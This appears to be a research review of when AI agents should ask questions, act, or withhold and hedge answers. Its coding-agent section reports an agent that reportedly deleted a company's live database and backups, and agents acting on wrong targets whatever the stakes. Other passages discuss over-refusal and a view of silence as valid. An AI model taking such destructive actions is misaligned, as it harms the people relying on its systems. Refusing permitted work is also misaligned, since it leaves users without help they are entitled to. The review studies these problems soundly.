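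*SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of coding agents that work for a simulated client, has a separate phase in which the agent inspects the client's materials and asks focused questions. The agent can't write code until it has finished asking. With such a phase, the agent in the office could have read all 40 folders and found yesterday's edit while the manager was still at her desk.

### A separate rule for acting and asking

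*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) proposes an explicit decision layer for agents. One component estimates whether the agent has enough information, and a fixed rule turns that estimate into an action. Many current systems do both in a single model call, which makes it hard to tell whether a mistake came from a bad estimate or a bad decision.

Sun's simplest test is booking a meeting, which requires a date, a start time, a duration and the names of those attending. On each turn, a language model marks each detail as given or missing, and ordinary code applies this rule:

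1. If the last attempt to create the event failed, ask the user.
2. Otherwise, if the user has given all four details, create the event.
3. Otherwise, ask for all the missing details in one question.

The first line prevents the agent from repeating a failed action without new information. Some test requests left out details, while others gave them in an unusable form, such as "Jack's usual slot". A simulated user supplied the details when asked, and each run had a limit of six turns.

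Sun compared the rule with two alternatives that used the same small model, IBM's Granite 4 Micro. One retried after each failure. The other had a prompt telling it to choose between asking and creating the event. The last two columns show the average number of wasted attempts per run.

| Missing details | Success, retrying | Success, prompt | Success, rule | Wasted, prompt | Wasted, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
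| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0% | 75% | 100% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 2.90 | 0.10 |

The agent that only retried never succeeded when anything was missing, so asking was essential here. The rule's advantage over the prompt is harder to interpret. The rule asks for everything at once, whereas a model that asks for four details one by one has little room for error in six turns. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better questions.

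The separate layer made faults easy to find. With Llama 3 8B, the rule succeeded in only half of the runs in which the request omitted the duration. The logs showed that the model had correctly marked the duration as missing and the rule had correctly triggered a question, but the question was about the date and time. Sun changed only the prompt for writing questions, and the success rate rose to 100%.

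A fixed rule can't correct a bad estimate. When a request mentioned "the usual team", Llama marked the attendees as given and tried to invite "the usual team". The attempt failed and the rule made the agent ask, but the user answered "Yes", which didn't name anyone.

### Acting, asking or going back

Sun's second test adds the option of revising an earlier step. The agent has to find one person among 200 from a partial description. It can ask for another detail, look at a candidate's profile, or reject that candidate and try another. It uses two scores, the first of which is 1 divided by the number of remaining candidates. The agent looks at a profile once this score reaches 0.4, which means two or fewer candidates remain, or when only one detail is still unknown. The second score estimates whether the profile belongs to the right person, and the agent accepts the profile at 0.5 or above.

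After a rejection, the agent uses the first score to decide what to do next. If only one other candidate is left, the agent tries it, but if nine are left, it asks for another detail.

In the hardest of five scenarios, the rule succeeded every time, compared with 60% for retrying and 35% for a prompted model. Writing the policy into the prompt didn't help. In that scenario, a failed visit also ruled out another candidate, but only the system with the explicit rule kept track of this, and the prompted models never received the new count. In two other scenarios where the count they received was enough, the model with the policy in its prompt succeeded 95% and 100% of the time. These results support keeping good records more than they support taking the decision away from the model.

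In the third test, models searched for passages that answer a question. On questions that needed more than one search, the prompted model found the answer about one time in eight, while a version that first scored whether its passages were sufficient found it about seven times in eight. In 64% of its failures, the prompted model wrote that the answer wasn't in the passages and then stopped searching anyway.

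None of the three tests lets the agent give up and say so. Under the calendar rule, the agent keeps asking until the turns run out, so a stop-loss version would need a fourth line telling it not to create the event after a set number of unhelpful replies. Failed attempts were also harmless in this test, whereas a real calendar might already have sent invitations.

### When to stop asking and act

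At Carnegie Mellon University, Liu and Gottron, in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, treat the choice to "stop asking and start acting" as an optimal termination problem. One of their intended uses is in maternal health programmes, where an agent would clear up ambiguities in officials' priorities before it committed to a plan for distributing resources. The formal criterion comes from Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*. The agent should choose its stopping point t to maximise the expected value of

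γᵗ × r,

where r measures the quality of the final answer and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the reward for each extra question. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an agent has a 60% chance of a right diagnosis after five questions. Stopping is worth 0.95⁵ × 0.6, or 0.46. If a sixth question would raise the chance to 70%, asking it is worth 0.51, so the agent should continue. If it would raise the chance only to 61%, asking is worth 0.45, and the agent should stop.

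CaRT trains a model to recognise when to stop asking questions, using pairs of simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. In one conversation of each pair, the last question raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the model should stop. In the other, a different last question leaves the chance below 30%, so the model should continue. The model also learns from explanations of each choice written by GPT-4o.

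The CaRT model, which has 3 billion parameters, chose better stopping points than a fixed limit with the same average number of questions. A model trained on randomly chosen conversations learned to stop when a conversation got long, whatever the patient had said. On skin conditions, which weren't in the training data, that model did worse than a fixed limit, while CaRT still did better than the limit, but by a smaller margin.

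On 102 test conversations, the untrained model chose correctly between stopping and continuing 57% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 85%, while training on the pairs with explanations raised it only to 66%. The researchers suspect that the model trained without explanations had fitted the training examples too closely.

CaRT's criterion can't produce a stop-loss rule as it stands. A wrong diagnosis scores 0 rather than a negative number, so guessing never scores worse than giving no diagnosis. The paper also excludes test conversations in which the chance of a correct diagnosis never reached 10%, which are the cases where a system should withhold one.

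### A robot with two bowls

An earlier system, KnowNo, asks for help whenever more than one action remains plausible. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, illustrate it with a robot that sees a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on a kitchen counter. A person tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model suggests possible actions and assigns each a confidence:

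| Possible action | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 |
| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 |

KnowNo always adds another option, "an option not listed here". It then keeps every action that scores above a cutoff, which it sets by applying a conformal method to a calibration set. In this example the cutoff is 0.21 and two actions remain, so the robot asks whether the person means the plastic bowl or the metal one. If only one had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

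A task with several steps needs a stricter cutoff. If a robot has a 95% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task only 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, using the lowest confidence that the model gives to a correct action at any step. In tests, it needed 10% to 24% less help than other methods. However, a person has to halt the robot if the right action isn't among the options it offers, because it doesn't stop on its own.

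Later work has tried to improve the confidence scores and the questions. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether an action is feasible, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that the robot needs help less often. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly, and looks for questions that are easier to answer.

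In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo, LBAP's method and a third method on 1,000 pairs of ambiguous and clear kitchen instructions. All three had difficulty, and the researchers suspect that the probabilities a model assigns to its options are a poor measure of its uncertainty. The newest models they used were GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B.

They also distinguish questions that only the user can answer from those a robot should usually answer for itself. A robot should ask whether to pour coffee into the glass mug or the ceramic one, but it should heat food on a microwave-safe plate without asking. By that standard, KnowNo's question about the bowls may be unnecessary, although Ivanova and colleagues accept obvious questions more readily when safety is involved.

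### An uncertainty signal too weak to stop on

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether newer models can detect when they are about to pick the wrong object. In the puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces, while an AI sees 24 available pieces and places them. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the AI should ask which one.

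Working from images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The researchers then varied how specific the instructions were. Errors rose from 0% with the most specific wording to 77% with the vaguest. With each step toward vaguer wording, the share of turns on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1.

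Adding similar pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50%, but the models placed pieces about as often as before. The researchers also asked the models to divide their confidence among all the pieces. When similar pieces were present, a model often switched its first choice to one of them with nearly as much confidence as it had had in the right piece, so its uncertainty barely rose.

Across the three models, the uncertainty score separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. If a model stopped whenever its uncertainty was above the median, it would catch 57% to 68% of its wrong placements but also stop 41% to 48% of its right ones. If half of 100 placements were wrong, the midpoints of these ranges would mean about 31 useful stops, 22 needless stops and 19 missed mistakes.

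The researchers also used the score to choose which of GPT-4.1's messages should carry a warning, and asked people to judge the placements. When the same messages carried warnings, people accepted fewer wrong placements (50%, down from 57%) but also fewer right ones (60%, down from 79%). For the turns in this experiment, the model's confidence predicted whether a placement was right no better than chance.

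### Coding agents that guess

Acting on the wrong object does more harm when the object is a database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. Car-rental businesses relied on the system.

Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents didn't need permission for individual commands. A program then compared the system before and after each run. A few runs fit none of these columns:

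| Agent software and model | Correct action only | Wrong target or too broad | Asked | Stopped without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% | 7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% | 28% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% | 19% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 4% |

DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks correctly and also did the most damage, because it nearly always acted. A test that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

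Once an agent acted, the outcome depended mostly on how well the instruction identified the target. When the instruction gave an exact name, 68% of actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 9% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

The potential damage hardly affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach shared or live systems. Under the threshold formula, they should have required more confidence when a mistake would do more damage. Most of the models tested were small and cheap, and larger ones may be more careful.

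The surrounding software also affected how often a model asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking, though they didn't test this.

The study counted questions but didn't answer them, so it can't show how many tasks would have succeeded with a reply. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 incomplete software requests, letting an agent question a simulated user before it started work. It reports that asking too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant or unusable replies offset what the agent learns.

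An agent can also state an assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) treats as a separate response in its study of research agents. This works well for a report, because a reader who disagrees with the assumption can ask for another version. Stating the assumption does not help if the agent immediately acts on it by deleting a database.

### What a safe stop needs

The first requirement is that somebody can reverse what the agent has done. In the office, the agent could copy all 40 folders to the new drive, check the copies, and leave every deletion until the end. If it then had to stop, the staff could keep using the old drive, and stopping would do almost no harm. The threshold would return to about 0.95, and the agent could wait for the manager. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent should settle any doubts before it takes them.

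The agent also has to report exactly what it has done. In the puzzle study, people who judged recorded turns without seeing the board accepted 78% of wrong placements when they read the AI's usual messages, which often repeated the vague description in the instruction. Adding a precise description of the piece lowered acceptance of wrong placements to 57%, while acceptance of correct placements stayed at 79%.

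Finally, the agent should ask the remaining question in a form the user can answer. The manager might find this message in the morning: "I've copied all 40 folders to the new drive and deleted nothing. The Mill Lane folder is labelled 'finished', but somebody edited a drawing in it yesterday. Should I keep it as a current project?"

Developers can't rely on the agent alone to stop, because the potential damage had little effect on its choices. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should block destructive commands until someone confirms them. Requiring confirmation of every command would probably work less well. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests may be harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading them.

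## Withholding an answer or giving it with its doubt stated

A system that is still unsure after a clarifying turn could avoid false clarity without a stop-loss rule by giving its best answer and stating how doubtful it is. If a user asks how many people visited a museum in 1911, it might reply, "Perhaps 40,000, but I'm guessing from later years." The user then has an estimate and a reason to check it. Whether this is better than no answer depends on how accurately the system states its doubt and on how people respond to the warning.

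### The case for silence

People are poor at judging from a chatbot's writing whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

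In a small think-aloud study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in nine instances and disagreeing in four. A warning attached to a fluent answer has to overcome this tendency to agree, a problem that withholding the answer avoids.

A hedge is also useless if nobody reads it before something irreversible happens. Timothy Lesaca, a psychiatrist, makes this case for medicine in *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026), pointing out that a drug recommendation can be catastrophic if it overlooks a pregnancy or severe kidney disease. He wants medical AI to "ask when you must, and stop when answering would be unsafe", which is nearly a stop-loss rule.

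Lesaca's main example is UpToDate Expert AI, a clinical reference tool that reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions in a study where general-purpose models performed best. That figure alone doesn't show that the tool declined the right questions. Lesaca suggests examining each refusal to see whether information was missing, how high the risk was, and whether the tool directed the doctor somewhere safer.

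*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise states that low-confidence answers to high-stakes questions usually do more harm than refusals, but it offers this as motivation for the study, not as a finding. *Why Silence Might Be the Most Ethical Response*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats not responding at all as a valid state for a model to stay in.

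### Matching the words to the model's own doubt

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for hedging answers instead of withholding them. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer given with suitable doubt no longer counts as one. The new definition alone does not help a user who acts on the wrong answer. Their standard for hedging matters more. They call it faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence conveyed by the wording should match the model's own confidence in that particular answer.

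They measure the match as follows:

1. The model answers the same question k times. Its intrinsic confidence in an answer is 1 minus the share of these samples that contradict it.
2. Another language model estimates how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging only by the wording. This is the answer's decisiveness.
3. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, averaged over all the claims in the response.

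Suppose a model says that a series is on CBS, and four of its ten samples contradict this, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If "It's on CBS" reads as 95% certain, the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence is 0.35 and faithfulness is 0.65. If "I think it's CBS, but I'm not sure" reads as 65% certain, faithfulness is 0.95.

A model can in principle meet this standard without knowing whether its answer is right, because it only has to detect its own inconsistency. But a model that gives the same wrong name ten times should, by this standard, state the name without expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only greater knowledge will remove them. A stop-loss rule based on agreement between samples has the same drawback, because it would release these mistakes too.

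### How many right answers does a strict limit discard?

Yona and colleagues argue mainly that withholding discards too much. They illustrate this with a simulation of 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew the confidence scores of the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published results for real models, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71.

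Raising the threshold for giving an answer until errors fell from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of right answers lost was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The published AUROCs that Yona and colleagues collected for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

These losses come from invented data, so they show what can happen at a given AUROC and don't measure any particular model. The simulation also counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. For every 100 questions, the results are roughly:

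| Filter | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Withheld | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |

With an AUROC of 0.71, about one in eight of the answers that users see is still wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers, according to a calculation from the same two distributions.

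Real systems can do much better than that. In Dong and Shinnou's tests on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B lost about 24% of its right answers under a 5% limit on risk. Qwen2.5-3B lost about 78%, even excluding the trials in which no threshold passed. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model and on how well the scores separate its most confident answers.

Even with better calibration, a filter can still withhold right answers, because it can't separate them from wrong answers with the same confidence. In Yona and colleagues' example, every answer has 60% confidence and exactly 60% are right. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the filter withholds every answer, including the 60 in every 100 that are right. A hedging system would give all 100, each marked as only fairly certain.

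However, discarding half of the right answers can be worthwhile. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts L points, the filter with an AUROC of 0.71 scores 36 − 5L per 100 questions, and answering everything scores 75 − 25L. The filter scores higher when L is above 1.95, meaning that a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

### What a hedge needs from the user

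The same figures show when a hedge improves on silence. The filter withholds 39 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 questions. Suppose the system gives these 59 answers with a warning instead, and people act on a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The hedged answers are then worth

39a − 20bL,

compared with 0 for withholding them.

If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, they act on both equally often (a = b), and a hedged answer is better than silence only when L is below 1.95. Above that, users lose on average by acting on hedged answers. With L = 4, people would have to act on right answers more than twice as often as on wrong ones for hedging to be better than silence.

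A programmer who can run a doubtful line of code, or a historian who can look up the museum's annual report, could easily use an answer given with its doubt stated. Somebody who has no way to check the answer probably couldn't. Yona and colleagues compare a hedging model to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, but the comparison fits best when the user can check the answer, as a doctor can by ordering a test.

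### Do people act on the warning?

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then simulated a model that hedges appropriately by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people were better at judging the model's accuracy than they had been with its ordinary explanations.

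The hedge improved participants' judgement of the model, but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked specialised knowledge, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with.

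The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues shows that people can use accurate warnings, but the model's own uncertainty was not a good enough guide to where to put them. When the researchers put warnings on all the incorrect placements and no others, people accepted 34% of those placements, down from 59%, and still accepted most of the correct ones. Warnings based on the model's uncertainty brought no significant benefit, and 13 of the 42 were on correct placements.

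Other models also hedge poorly. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness measure that weights each level of confidence equally. A score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

A standard disclaimer such as "probably right" doesn't help users decide which answers to check first, because it is the same on every answer.

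Training a model to hedge well is difficult because fixed examples go out of date. If the training data label a fact as uncertain but the model has already learned it, training teaches the model to express doubt that doesn't match its confidence. The model may also learn a superficial habit, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Yona and colleagues add that the later stages of training tend to make models overconfident, which weakens the signal a hedge should convey.

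Abstentions can be just as misleading, because they can reflect the format of a question rather than a lack of knowledge. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to questions made models abstain much more often, and that they answered most of those questions correctly once the option was removed.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

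Experiments on human decisions have compared showing a doubtful prediction with withholding it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI system sorted the photographs by whether they contained animals and left the uncertain ones to people.

The researchers showed 80 of these doubtful photographs to 198 participants. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The table gives the participants' accuracy. The two figures for photographs with a prediction are derived from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

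| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral note | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral note | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were most accurate when they saw only the deferral note. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people concentrate harder, because they took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult. Adding the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by about three points. People gained less from right predictions than they lost from wrong ones. Without the deferral note, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others.

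A deferral note with a prediction is similar to a hedged answer, so this result favours withholding. But the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. With only two possible answers, its predictions were no better than chance, and no wording could have made them useful. A 50% chance of being right would be far more informative for a question with hundreds of possible answers. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other data, other uses or more expert users.

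### When clinicians read too much into an abstention

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested withholding on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with trouble breathing and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

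Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI system that scored each disease from 0 to 100. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the system replaced its doubtful scores with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to make this filter nearly ideal. It withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right.

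The table covers only the diseases for which the filter would withhold the prediction:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left without needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For this condition, a missed treatment may be the more harmful mistake. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% clinicians achieved alone, but missed treatments rose significantly.

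The clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The diseases with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. The two groups also differed in age and profession, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

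This is a problem for most of the evidence for withholding answers. Studies of selective prediction usually assume that people who get no answer decide as they would have without the system. Here they did worse on the decisions where a mistake could do most harm, even with a filter better than any real one. The effect could be smaller when a system withholds its only answer, because no other predictions would draw attention away from the missing one.

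### Do users accept being refused?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with right and wrong answers in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people a series of 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, depending on the group. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, either too little information or conflicting information.

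People were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent. This suggests that a system with a stop-loss rule should explain why it is withholding an answer, but that explaining won't help if it withholds too often.

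People rated the answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those from a system that never did. A careful system may therefore give better answers without its users noticing. People with a strong desire for definite answers gave refusing systems lower overall ratings and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People can be satisfied with an answer that doesn't benefit them. The questions came from a benchmark, so a wrong answer had little consequence for the participants. Someone who had taken the wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice would probably rate the answer differently. But developers use people's ratings to train models, and ratings like these would reward a model for guessing. The study didn't include hedged answers, which participants might have preferred to refusals.

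### Withholding only the doubtful parts

Many responses contain several claims, and a system doesn't have to treat them all alike. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way of training a model to leave out only what it is likely to get wrong:

1. The original model writes a response to a training question.
2. A program splits the response into individual facts, steps of reasoning or lines of code.
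3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, compares these parts with the correct answer and looks for errors.
4. In a biography, where each fact stands alone, the wrong facts are deleted. In maths, medicine and coding, where later parts depend on earlier ones, "Unsure from here" replaces everything from the first error onwards.
5. The original model trains on the edited responses and learns to stop where its ability runs out.

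To make the model more cautious, the researchers sample several responses in step 1 and edit one of the less accurate ones. Each level of caution requires separate training, so HALT is no easier to adjust than other forms of abstention training.

At its most cautious setting, a HALT version of Llama3-70B trained on all four subjects got 87% of its statements right, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Its answers were 53% as complete as those of the ordinarily trained model. Because that model's answers were also far from complete, the HALT model gave on average only 25% of the correct statements that a full answer needed.

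These figures imply that for every 100 statements full answers would need, the ordinary model gives roughly 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model gives roughly 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT therefore gives up 22 right statements to avoid 41 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong statement does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which is a fairly low threshold.

The calculation treats all statements as equally useful, but they often aren't. A short biography with no errors can still be useful, but half a solution to a maths problem doesn't give the answer. When GPT-5 compared responses from a less cautious HALT model and the original model, it chose HALT's for 66% of the biographies but only 42% to 45% of the prompts on the other subjects.

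Biographies have a different weakness, because HALT removes doubtful facts from them without marking the gaps. If a biography doesn't mention a prison sentence, the reader may conclude that there wasn't one, much as the clinicians may have done with a missing prediction.

A variant called Add-On HALT keeps the doubtful parts and labels them as uncertain. In tests on maths, medicine and coding, the unlabelled parts were about as accurate as ordinary HALT's answers, and the full response was about as complete as after ordinary training. The same training method can produce either a partial answer or a hedged one. For code, labelling doubtful lines seems better than withholding them, since a programmer can test the marked lines. The researchers didn't test how people use either version.

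### What developers tell their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also instructs the model to express doubt when it would or should affect what the user does, and to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user for more information.

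The ranking allows both hedging and silence but doesn't determine when to use each. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −1 and −4. A hedged answer is then better than none when the model's confidence is above 1/1.7, or about 0.59, and a plain answer is better than a hedged one when confidence is above 3/3.3, or about 0.91. The system should therefore withhold its answer below 0.59, hedge between 0.59 and 0.91, and answer plainly above 0.91.

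With these values, a rule that only answers or abstains would have a single threshold of 0.8. Allowing hedged answers lets the system give some answers it would have withheld and attach a warning to some it would have given plainly. If users ignore warnings, a hedged wrong answer is as harmful as a confident one, and there is no range in which hedging is the best choice.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty, to convey no more or less confidence than it has, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that being unhelpful has real downsides and is not automatically safe. This is a reason not to withhold an answer merely because there is some doubt.

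The constitution says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time when Claude is carrying out a long task alone. It suggests that Claude ask questions while continuing to work, and keep its choices clear and reversible. But pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay before a potentially destructive action. Neither company gives a numerical threshold, so whoever deploys the model still has to decide how much doubt is too much.
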